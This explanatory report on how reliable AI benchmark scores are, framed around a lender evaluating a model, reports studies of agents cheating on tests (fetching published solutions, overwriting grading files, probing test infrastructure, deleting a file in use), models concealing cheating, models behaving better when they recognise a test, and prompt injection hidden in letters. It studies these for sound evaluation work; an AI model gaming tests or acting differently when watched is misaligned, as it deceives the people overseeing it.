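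Consistency matters because two systems with the same score can need very different safeguards. If the lender's system always misreads letters about self-employment, the lender can send those letters to a person. If it fails on different letters every time, the lender can't tell which ones to send. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore recommends that NIST treat reliability as a separate objective and advise running every task several times. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly.

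All these calculations assume that the grades are correct. When another AI model does the grading, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that simple standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these sources of error.

### How well do published benchmarks do?

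Bean and colleagues did the broadest review of these practices. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 by using a language model to screen for relevance. They had first checked the model's decisions against human ones on 50 articles. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded how each benchmark defined the quality it was meant to measure, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

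| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality being measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the 78.2% is less reassuring than it looks, because almost half of the definitions concerned qualities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The 16.0% is the hardest figure to excuse because, unlike defining harmlessness, calculating a standard error from the list of right and wrong answers takes only a minute.

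The counts are approximate because most articles had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, including some influential ones.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, and choose representative tasks. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for contamination (benchmark questions appearing in a model's training data). They should also compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

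Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems. They approve of its clear definition and its freshly written questions. However, the paper that introduced GSM8K does not analyse the models' errors, and a model may fail a problem through a slip in calculation even when its reasoning is sound. The paper's own model had a calculator to deal with this, but the benchmark does not include one. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that anyone who uses it as a test of logical reasoning needs to provide more evidence.

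Their review covers what benchmark authors wrote, so it can't establish whether the benchmarks work. Desai and colleagues examined that by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were suitable for the main analysis. Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank the models more similarly than two that measure different qualities.

Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same safety quality, such as refusing dangerous requests, often ranked models in quite different orders. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

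These results don't prove that the benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety label may cover several distinct qualities, in which case low agreement would be expected. A model that is better at nearly everything will also do well on tests of both reasoning and knowledge, even if the two are different abilities, and the study's analysis did not remove this effect. But the lender should hesitate to read 80% as a measure of financial reasoning, because the score may mostly reflect the model's general capability.

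### From "scored 80%" to "fit for this use"

The head of credit wants to know whether the system is fit to advise loan officers. The supplier's score would show this only if all of the following were true.

| Premise | Does the benchmark support it? |
|---|---|
| The model answered 400 of the 500 questions correctly | Yes, if the records and answer key are sound |
| It would answer about 80% of similar questions correctly | Yes, within the margin of error, if the sample was a fair one |
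| Its correct answers reflect financial reasoning | Partly, if there is separate evidence of construct validity |
| Judging loan applications takes mainly this kind of reasoning | No |
| The lender's whole system performs as well as the model alone | No |
| The result will hold for next year's applications and the version of the model then in use | No |
| Loan officers will catch enough of the system's mistakes | No |
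| The harm from the remaining mistakes is acceptable | No, this is a judgement about costs and values |

A "no" here means the lender needs other evidence for the premise, which may still be true. Even a score of 99% wouldn't change any of these answers.

To find the gaps, Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, has the assessor record each study's test object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Where one study's entries don't match those of the next, the argument needs more evidence to connect them. In the lender's case, every entry differs. The supplier tested a bare model on exam questions and counted correct answers, whereas the lender will run a complete system on real letters and count wrong recommendations.

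Some sellers skip these steps. Reynolds describes legal research companies that advertised their AI tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because the tools retrieved their material from trusted databases. The databases may well have been trustworthy, but nobody had shown that the tools' answers were accurate. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

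Even when the entries match, it may not be valid to combine two sound results. Suppose system A scores higher than system B on a benchmark and makes fewer mistakes on the lender's applications, 10 per 100 compared with 20. A separate study of both systems finds that loan officers catch 77% of mistakes. The lender multiplies each system's mistake rate by the 23% that officers miss, expects about 2 uncaught mistakes per 100 applications from A and 5 from B, and buys A.

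But the 77% is an average across both systems. A's mistakes are fluent and plausible, so officers catch only 5 of its 10, while B's are clumsy and officers catch 18 of its 20. A therefore leaves 5 uncaught mistakes per 100 applications, and B leaves only 2. These figures are invented to illustrate Reynolds's warning that reviewers may be more inclined to trust the errors of high-scoring systems. The lender would have to measure each system's catch rate separately to discover the problem.

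The lender can avoid much of this chain by testing its own system on its own cases, as it did with the 2,000 past applications. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local test bypasses the benchmark rather than confirming it. NIST's separate draft guidance, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers assessments that an organisation designs around its own goals.

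The number of premises the lender needs also depends on what it plans to do with the score. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) proposes specifying the action a score is meant to support before interpreting it for deployment. If the lender only wants to choose three models out of thirty for closer testing, the score only needs to indicate roughly which ones will do better on its work. A mistake at that stage would waste some testing or make the lender overlook a good-value model. To put a system into service, the lender needs every premise in the table.

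### What benchmarks do well

A benchmark's great advantage is that it is easy to repeat. Two senior underwriters needed weeks to judge 2,000 applications, but a computer can run a system through 500 questions and check its responses against an answer key every night. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face recommended automated tests for assessing small changes to a system, because developers can run them often. She also thought benchmarks were useful for comparing a model with its earlier versions or with other models.

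Comparing versions of a model avoids several of the difficulties above. The questions, scoring rule and conditions stay the same, so the lender can compare results question by question. If the supplier updates its model and the score drops from 80% to 70%, the lender should investigate before relying on the new version, even if it doesn't know exactly what the benchmark measures. A steady score is much weaker evidence that the update was harmless, because the update may have damaged something the questions don't cover, such as the reading of long letters.

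Benchmarks also suit risks that are much the same wherever people use a model. An insulting reply is a fault in a bank, a school or a hospital, so a supplier can test for insults once and every customer benefits. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks can measure qualities of a system's immediate output, such as accuracy or toxicity, but not what happens after people read the output and act on it.

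For these general risks, one benchmark is seldom enough. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed poorly in Desai and colleagues' study, so a supplier should use several and publish each result. It should also test whether the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing dangerous ones, and Desai and colleagues found that models which did well on refusal tended to refuse harmless requests too. At the lender, such a model might refuse to read an applicant's letter explaining that missed payments followed domestic violence.

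According to Smith's summary of the NIST draft, automated benchmarks are most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less useful where the work is subjective, changes quickly or involves people in the process. Calculating a monthly payment is clearly the first kind of task, while advising a loan officer about a stranger's letter is closer to the second. The lender could reasonably use benchmarks to drop weak models early and watch for sudden changes, and keep its underwriters' time for judging the system on real applications.

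## What makes a benchmark score unreliable?

The supplier's 80% came with a margin of about 3.5 points, which allowed only for chance in the choice of questions. Other problems can change a score much more, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix them. The model may have been trained on the answers, or the supplier may have published its luckiest result. The grading may be wrong, or an agent may find a way to pass without doing the task. Scores also go out of date, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

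### Questions the model has seen before

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted. Suppose that 100 of the 500 finance questions were in the model's training data and that it remembers all the answers. If it gets 300 of the other 400 right, it scores 80%, although its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is only 75%, and someone who sees only the score can't tell that it is inflated.

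Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and checking whether the score falls. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little drop. Possible contamination is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a score without checking it.

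Training on questions similar to those in a test also raises scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of questions of the same type. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks. A developer could remove every exact copy of a test question from the training data and still keep most of this advantage.

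Agents can also find answers during the test. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, calls this solution contamination. It can happen even with questions written after the model's training ended. CAISI searched its old test records and found that GPT-5 had downloaded published solutions to three hacking puzzles, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to one. On a set of 498 software repairs, o3 twice looked up a later version of the program that already contained the fix.

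Evaluators can keep the questions secret and cut off internet access, but both remedies have limits. The security company Gray Swan keeps the questions private for every benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether the questions contain mistakes or resemble the work they care about. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts an evaluator as private if it hides any part of its process, a definition that includes even Chatbot Arena, where the public writes the questions. Secret questions can also leak. A tester who runs a model over the internet sends the questions to the model's supplier, and Singh and colleagues point out that companies serving their own models can collect every question Arena users put to those models. Cutting off internet access can make a task impossible. CAISI had left the connection open so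 that agents could install the software they needed, and o3 used the same installation tools to fetch the answers.

The lender's 2,000 past applications were never on the web, so contamination is a much smaller worry for its own test. The lender should still make sure the supplier can't keep them.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena uses votes to give each model a score, similar to a chess rating. Its organisers let some companies enter several versions of a model under false names and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found none from universities.

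To see how much luck this could add, they entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so the winner may also be slightly better. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and nobody can tell from the scores how much of that gap was real.

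Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this. Their interest is a reason to read their complaints about unequal treatment with care, but the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on their motives.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The Arena could enforce these rules because it runs the test, but nobody can enforce them for a benchmark that developers can download and run privately as many times as they like. Buyers can protect themselves better by testing the winning model again on fresh questions, since luck in the first result won't carry over to the second.

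### Wrong answer keys and weak graders

If 25 of the 500 answers in the finance key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least ten of the wrong answers, perhaps because it learned the key. The ranking of very good models may therefore depend more on errors in the key than on ability. Experts can recheck the answers, but they need to include a random sample of the ones marked right, because reviewing only those marked wrong can raise scores but can't remove undeserved points.

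Grading an agent is harder, because there may be no single correct answer to check against. A program has to inspect what the agent left behind, such as a changed booking or repaired software. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound result. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, seven broke the task condition and seven broke the grading condition.

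| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline bookings) | Some requests are impossible, and the grader passes any agent that changes nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
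| CVE-Bench (hacking websites) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | About 33 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a web browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent beat the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model. Anyone could have found the fault in an afternoon by running such an agent, and Zhu and colleagues include this kind of check in their list for benchmark designers. They also recommend running a reference solution to confirm that each task is possible, and investigating odd patterns, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

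Such checks catch only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. CAISI found another loophole in its own, partly private version of CVE-Bench. GPT-4o was supposed to bring down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. An AI grader doesn't guarantee better judgement either. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the AI grader accepted an empty reply as correct for questions that had no answer.

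### Agents that cheat

An agent may look for such loopholes. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In the institute's hacking tests, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. When a setup error made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system.

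Cheating can make a benchmark score almost meaningless. The research organisation METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
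| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a buyer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model could do if no shortcut were available.

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare in the records it reported on in 2025. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a far higher rate from the security company Dreadnode, which ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so over a third of the passes were false. Kouremetis compares this with a figure of 0.3% from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The comparison exaggerates the difference because NIST's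 figure is a share of all test records, while Dreadnode's is a share of passes. Newer models and freer access to published solutions could explain some of the remaining difference.

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from across the range.

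| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain small differences near the top of the table, though not the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates apply to the 25 test scenarios, and a model that rarely cheats in them might cheat more often in a lender's office.

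Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Dreadnode's study, instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, but some of that increase could be chance, because each model had only 23 tasks for each set of instructions.

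Detection of cheating is also limited. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out. AISI therefore uses an AI monitor to search the records and has people review them, but it treats the monitor's count as a minimum. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably record when an agent uses one. This count covers only the planted loopholes, and an agent that ignores them may still find others.

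When agents work together, cheating may spread even if a reviewer catches it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Testing agents one at a time would miss this effect, so assessors have to let agents share their work during testing if they will share it in use.

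### How fast benchmarks age

Even an honest and correctly graded score describes only the models available at the time, so it can soon be out of date. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, 13 months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times as high.

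The projects are much less out of date than that first score. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, so the index still separates strong models and leaves plenty of room for improvement. A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models when they get nearly everything right, because the remaining differences then come mostly from chance and mistakes in the answer key. It can also become less reliable before then, as OSWorld did when the websites used in its tasks changed.

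When nearly all models do well on a benchmark, a score of 99% can't help the lender choose between them, though a drop in the score can still show that an update has broken something. Harder questions make the differences between models visible again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier years. Evaluators can reduce that problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, but this means doing the work twice.

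### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Researchers can also show the model records of tests and ordinary conversations and ask it which are which. A third method is to look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies such suspicions.

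In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research recalls first seeing unprompted remarks of this kind from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Later in 2025, Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the model telling testers that it thought they were testing it. The reference site Longterm Wiki gives a detection rate of 58% for that model, against 22% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1. It adds that Apollo couldn't assess Claude Opus 4.6 properly because the model's awareness was so strong. These figures clearly show an increase, but they come from different tests, so they don't measure how fast it is happening.

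A fall in such remarks is harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so. METR's observation that the same model reasoned a good deal about its test environment supports the second explanation.

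Recognising a test affects a model's score only if it changes how the model behaves. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same. Comparing the cases where the model voiced suspicion with the rest isn't enough, because the suspicious cases may also be the most extreme ones. Longterm Wiki summarises an experiment that came closer, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that remarks about testing fell from about 80% of cases to between 0% and 40%. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to what the model's developers intended, rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The adjustment may have disturbed the model in other ways, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole rise. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also conclude that awareness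 has already influenced the results of tests on current models.

The effect on an assurance argument is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises, a its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and b its rate in the others. The test will show a rate of

ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The test will show a failure rate of 1%. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the failure rate there will be close to 5%. If it recognises every test case, the results give no information about how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Similarly, the 0.8% cheating rate in Gray Swan's table applies to office use only if the model didn't behave better because it suspected a test. Models have also mistaken real systems for simulations.

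### Tests built from real conversations

One response is to build the test from real use. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts with people's past conversations with an earlier model. It removes that model's last reply and has the new, unreleased model write a replacement. OpenAI then checks the new replies for bad behaviour and uses them to estimate how often each kind will occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also describes using the method to discover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

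The test conversations are a representative sample of real ones, so they contain few signs that they are a test. OpenAI reports that models don't seem able to tell its simulated conversations from real traffic. Longterm Wiki records that models showed far less awareness of being tested in OpenAI's production-based tests of December 2025 than in its ordinary tests before release. The same work uncovered "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1. Because of a training bug, the model did sums in a web-browsing tool while appearing to search. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI finalized its predictions before looking at data from real use, according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI Taught AI to Fail in Private Before It Fails in Public*. This prevents a developer from quietly adjusting a forecast to fit the outcome.

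The method works worst for rare disasters. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without a failure support a failure rate below about 3 in 100,000, which could still mean many failures a day if millions of people use the model. OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better for rare, severe risks. The checker must also be able to spot misbehaviour in the replies. And because the new model writes only the last reply, the test can miss problems that build up over several of its replies.

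Privacy limits who can use the method. OpenAI describes its resampling of conversations as privacy-preserving, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and removing a name does not always hide whose story it is. A lender that wanted to replay applicants' letters would need a lawful basis for reusing them and strict control over who could read the results. Outside assessors usually have no such records. They could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people volunteered. OpenAI tested this by running five of its models on about 100,000 WildChat conversations and comparing the failures with those in recent private traffic. Before the test, it thought the two might not match, because people are less likely to volunteer sensitive conversations and use AI differently now than when the WildChat conversations were collected.

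### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Assessors need not discard every faulty benchmark. Zhu and colleagues accept that designers sometimes can't avoid faults, especially when they grade with tests or with an AI model. They ask designers to describe the faults, estimate their effect and publish suitable baselines. A reader who knows that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench can see that 35% is a poor score. If 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer work, an evaluator can drop them and report results on the other 33. Dreadnode published both the pass rate and the rate without cheating, and the second is useful to a buyer even though the first is badly inflated.

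Gray Swan's cheating rates for different models range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so a benchmark that counts cheating as success helps some models far more than others and may rank them in the wrong order. A fault that affects every model equally does less damage to comparisons. For example, five wrong answers in the key may lower all the scores by about one point and leave the order unchanged. Evaluation awareness is harder to allow for than cheating, because nobody has a reliable measure of how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

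The argument for imperfect benchmarks therefore depends on designers measuring and disclosing the faults, and few do. Eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or construction, and none met all the reporting standards. If the supplier of the lender's model can't say how it checked the answer key, how many versions it tried or whether anyone looked for cheating, the head of credit can't correct the 80% and should use it only to decide which models to test first.

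## How is a test fitted to one system and its setting?

The lender has so far tested its own system for only one risk, wrong recommendations. In a fuller test, the tester chooses which risks to examine, how to quantify them, which test cases to use, and which grader decides whether each output is acceptable. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, sets out these four choices in its report on a testing pilot.

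### The four choices at the lender

Suppose the lender's system now also drafts the letters that explain refusals. The lender might settle on this plan.

| Risk | Measure | Test cases | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | Shares of wrong approvals and wrong refusals | 2,000 past applications, drawn at random | Two senior underwriters |
| False reason in a refusal letter | Share of letters with a reason that the application doesn't support | Letters drafted for refused applicants in the same sample | A language model, which underwriters check on a sample |
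| Disclosure of another applicant's details | Share of runs with a disclosure | 30,000 applications, with invented account numbers planted in other people's files | A program that searches for the planted numbers |
| Instructions to the system hidden in a letter | Share of attacks that change the recommendation | Past letters with instructions that security testers have added | A program that compares recommendations with and without the instructions |

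Testers in the Singapore pilot chose which risks to test in two ways. Some worked through a comprehensive list, often based on regulations, and rated each risk for their application. Others started with what mattered most to the organisation and the people its system would affect. The foundation found that the list was more reassuring where regulation was the main concern, and that the second method was faster. The lender could use both, since a general list might omit the risk that refusal letters give false reasons.

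Measures with the same familiar name can differ in important ways. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source supports everything in an output, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a refusal letter says the applicant started a new job last month, but the application gives no starting date, the letter fails under the first meaning and passes under the second. The lender needs the first meaning because it shouldn't give applicants reasons it can't support.

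A measure can also give a vital fact no more weight than any other. In the foundation's example, a wrong number of polyps might make a summary of a colonoscopy report unacceptable, however good the rest is. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) suggests breaking long outputs into separate claims and calculating precision (the share of those claims that are correct) and completeness (the share of the expected claims that are included). If a refusal letter gives four reasons, three of them correct, and the underwriters had five, its precision is 3/4 and its completeness is 3/5. The lender might insist on perfect precision but tolerate omissions, unless a missing reason was the decisive one.

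The choice of grader affects how many cases the lender can test. Judging 30,000 tests for disclosures would have taken each underwriter 2,500 hours, but a program can search the outputs for planted account numbers in minutes. The program would miss a disclosure that doesn't contain one of those numbers, such as a remark about a neighbour's divorce, so the lender would still want people to read some of the outputs.

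### What Singapore's pilot tested

IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or bought applications using language models. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, seven of them in beta or open only to a limited group. The rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

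Each organisation decided which risks mattered most, and the testers had time to test only some of them. Inaccuracy was the most common risk, in 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, in nine each. Many testers combined several kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual but innocent use | 10 | Invented travellers with questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
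| Data specific to the use | 9 | Past patient records for a hospital's report summariser |
| Adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave | 7 | Attempts to get trade secrets out of a manufacturer's internal chatbot |
| Benchmarks | 5 | General content-safety questions for a public health assistant |

Testers used benchmarks mainly for general risks, such as toxic language and insecure code, because no public benchmark has the right answers to questions about a particular bank's internal documents. But offensive content is only partly a general risk. Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots to public bodies in Malaysia, worried about offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, so its tester wrote attacks for that setting. The foundation also counts data disclosure as a general risk, but IMDA's later Starter Kit points out that what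 an application can leak depends on the data it can access. This is true of the lender's system, since no public benchmark includes its applicants' files.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data. Some had a language model write test questions from the documents that a chatbot would use to answer them. This is quick, but such questions tend to have answers in the documents, whereas real customers also ask about things the documents leave out. To test an assistant for money-laundering investigators, Resaro introduced missing values and errors into 100 ordinary queries. Testers can find failures with invented cases like these, but they can't estimate how often the system will fail in use unless they know how common such cases are.

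Most testers ran only a few hundred cases. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%. Catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. Guardrails AI, one of the participating firms, writes in the foundation's report that about 10,000 are enough, and IMDA repeats the figure, but 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure even once.

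The pilot is good evidence about how these firms test. It can't show how well the 17 applications worked, because the organisers did not ask for the test results.

### What changed after the pilot

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. Siew (2025) reports in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that it extended testing to agents, data leakage and prompt injection, in which somebody slips instructions into the text a system reads. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The applications included a hiring agent and a chatbot that gives junior doctors guidance on drug doses. The same month, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation may help buyers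 find a competent tester, but it doesn't certify the systems that firm tests.

The Starter Kit turned the pilot's lessons into voluntary guidance. The draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts, and the final version of January 2026 added bias in decision-making. The kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for higher risks. These numbers are sensible for finding common faults, but 50 results without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

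### Language models as graders

Researchers call a language model that grades outputs an "LLM judge". A tester gives it the criteria, the case, the system's output and sometimes a correct answer for comparison, then asks for a verdict or a score. In the pilot, language models and people each graded outputs for 13 or 14 of the applications (the foundation's table and text disagree on which number applies to which group).

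Testers check the grader by having experts judge a random sample of the outputs it graded, without seeing its verdicts. For example, the lender's underwriters might read and judge 200 refusal letters.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Underwriters accept** | 172 | 8 |
| **Underwriters reject** | 8 | 12 |

The grader agrees with the underwriters on 184 letters, or 92%. But a grader that accepted every letter without reading it would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

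κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The underwriters and the grader each accept 90% of the letters, so they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.56, while a grader that accepts everything scores 0.

The lender should also look at the two kinds of mistake separately. Its grader misses 8 of the 20 bad letters and rejects 8 good ones, so the errors happen to cancel out and it reports the correct failure rate of 10%. If a later version of the system wrote bad letters 30% of the time, a grader with the same error rates would report about 21%.

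Published checks of language models as judges give mixed results. An early study found that strong models agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time on general chat, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Specialist work is harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, criteria and models.

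*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had language models grade AI tools using the same comparisons that clinical specialists had made. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. Rankings from two of the better graders correlated with the specialists' at 0.467 and 0.267 on average, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The graders also exaggerated the differences between tools. A hospital might safely use them to pick the best tool, but not to decide whether the second-best was nearly as good.

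Researchers can overstate how well an AI grader agrees with experts. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for drafting appeal judgments, had four legal experts check its AI grader on 50 random cases. On one category judgement the kappa was 0.452, which the paper calls substantial, though it counts as moderate on a widely used scale. Correlations on the other qualities ranged from 0.770 for consistency of the verdict down to 0.453 for consistency with the facts, which would matter a good deal to a lender.

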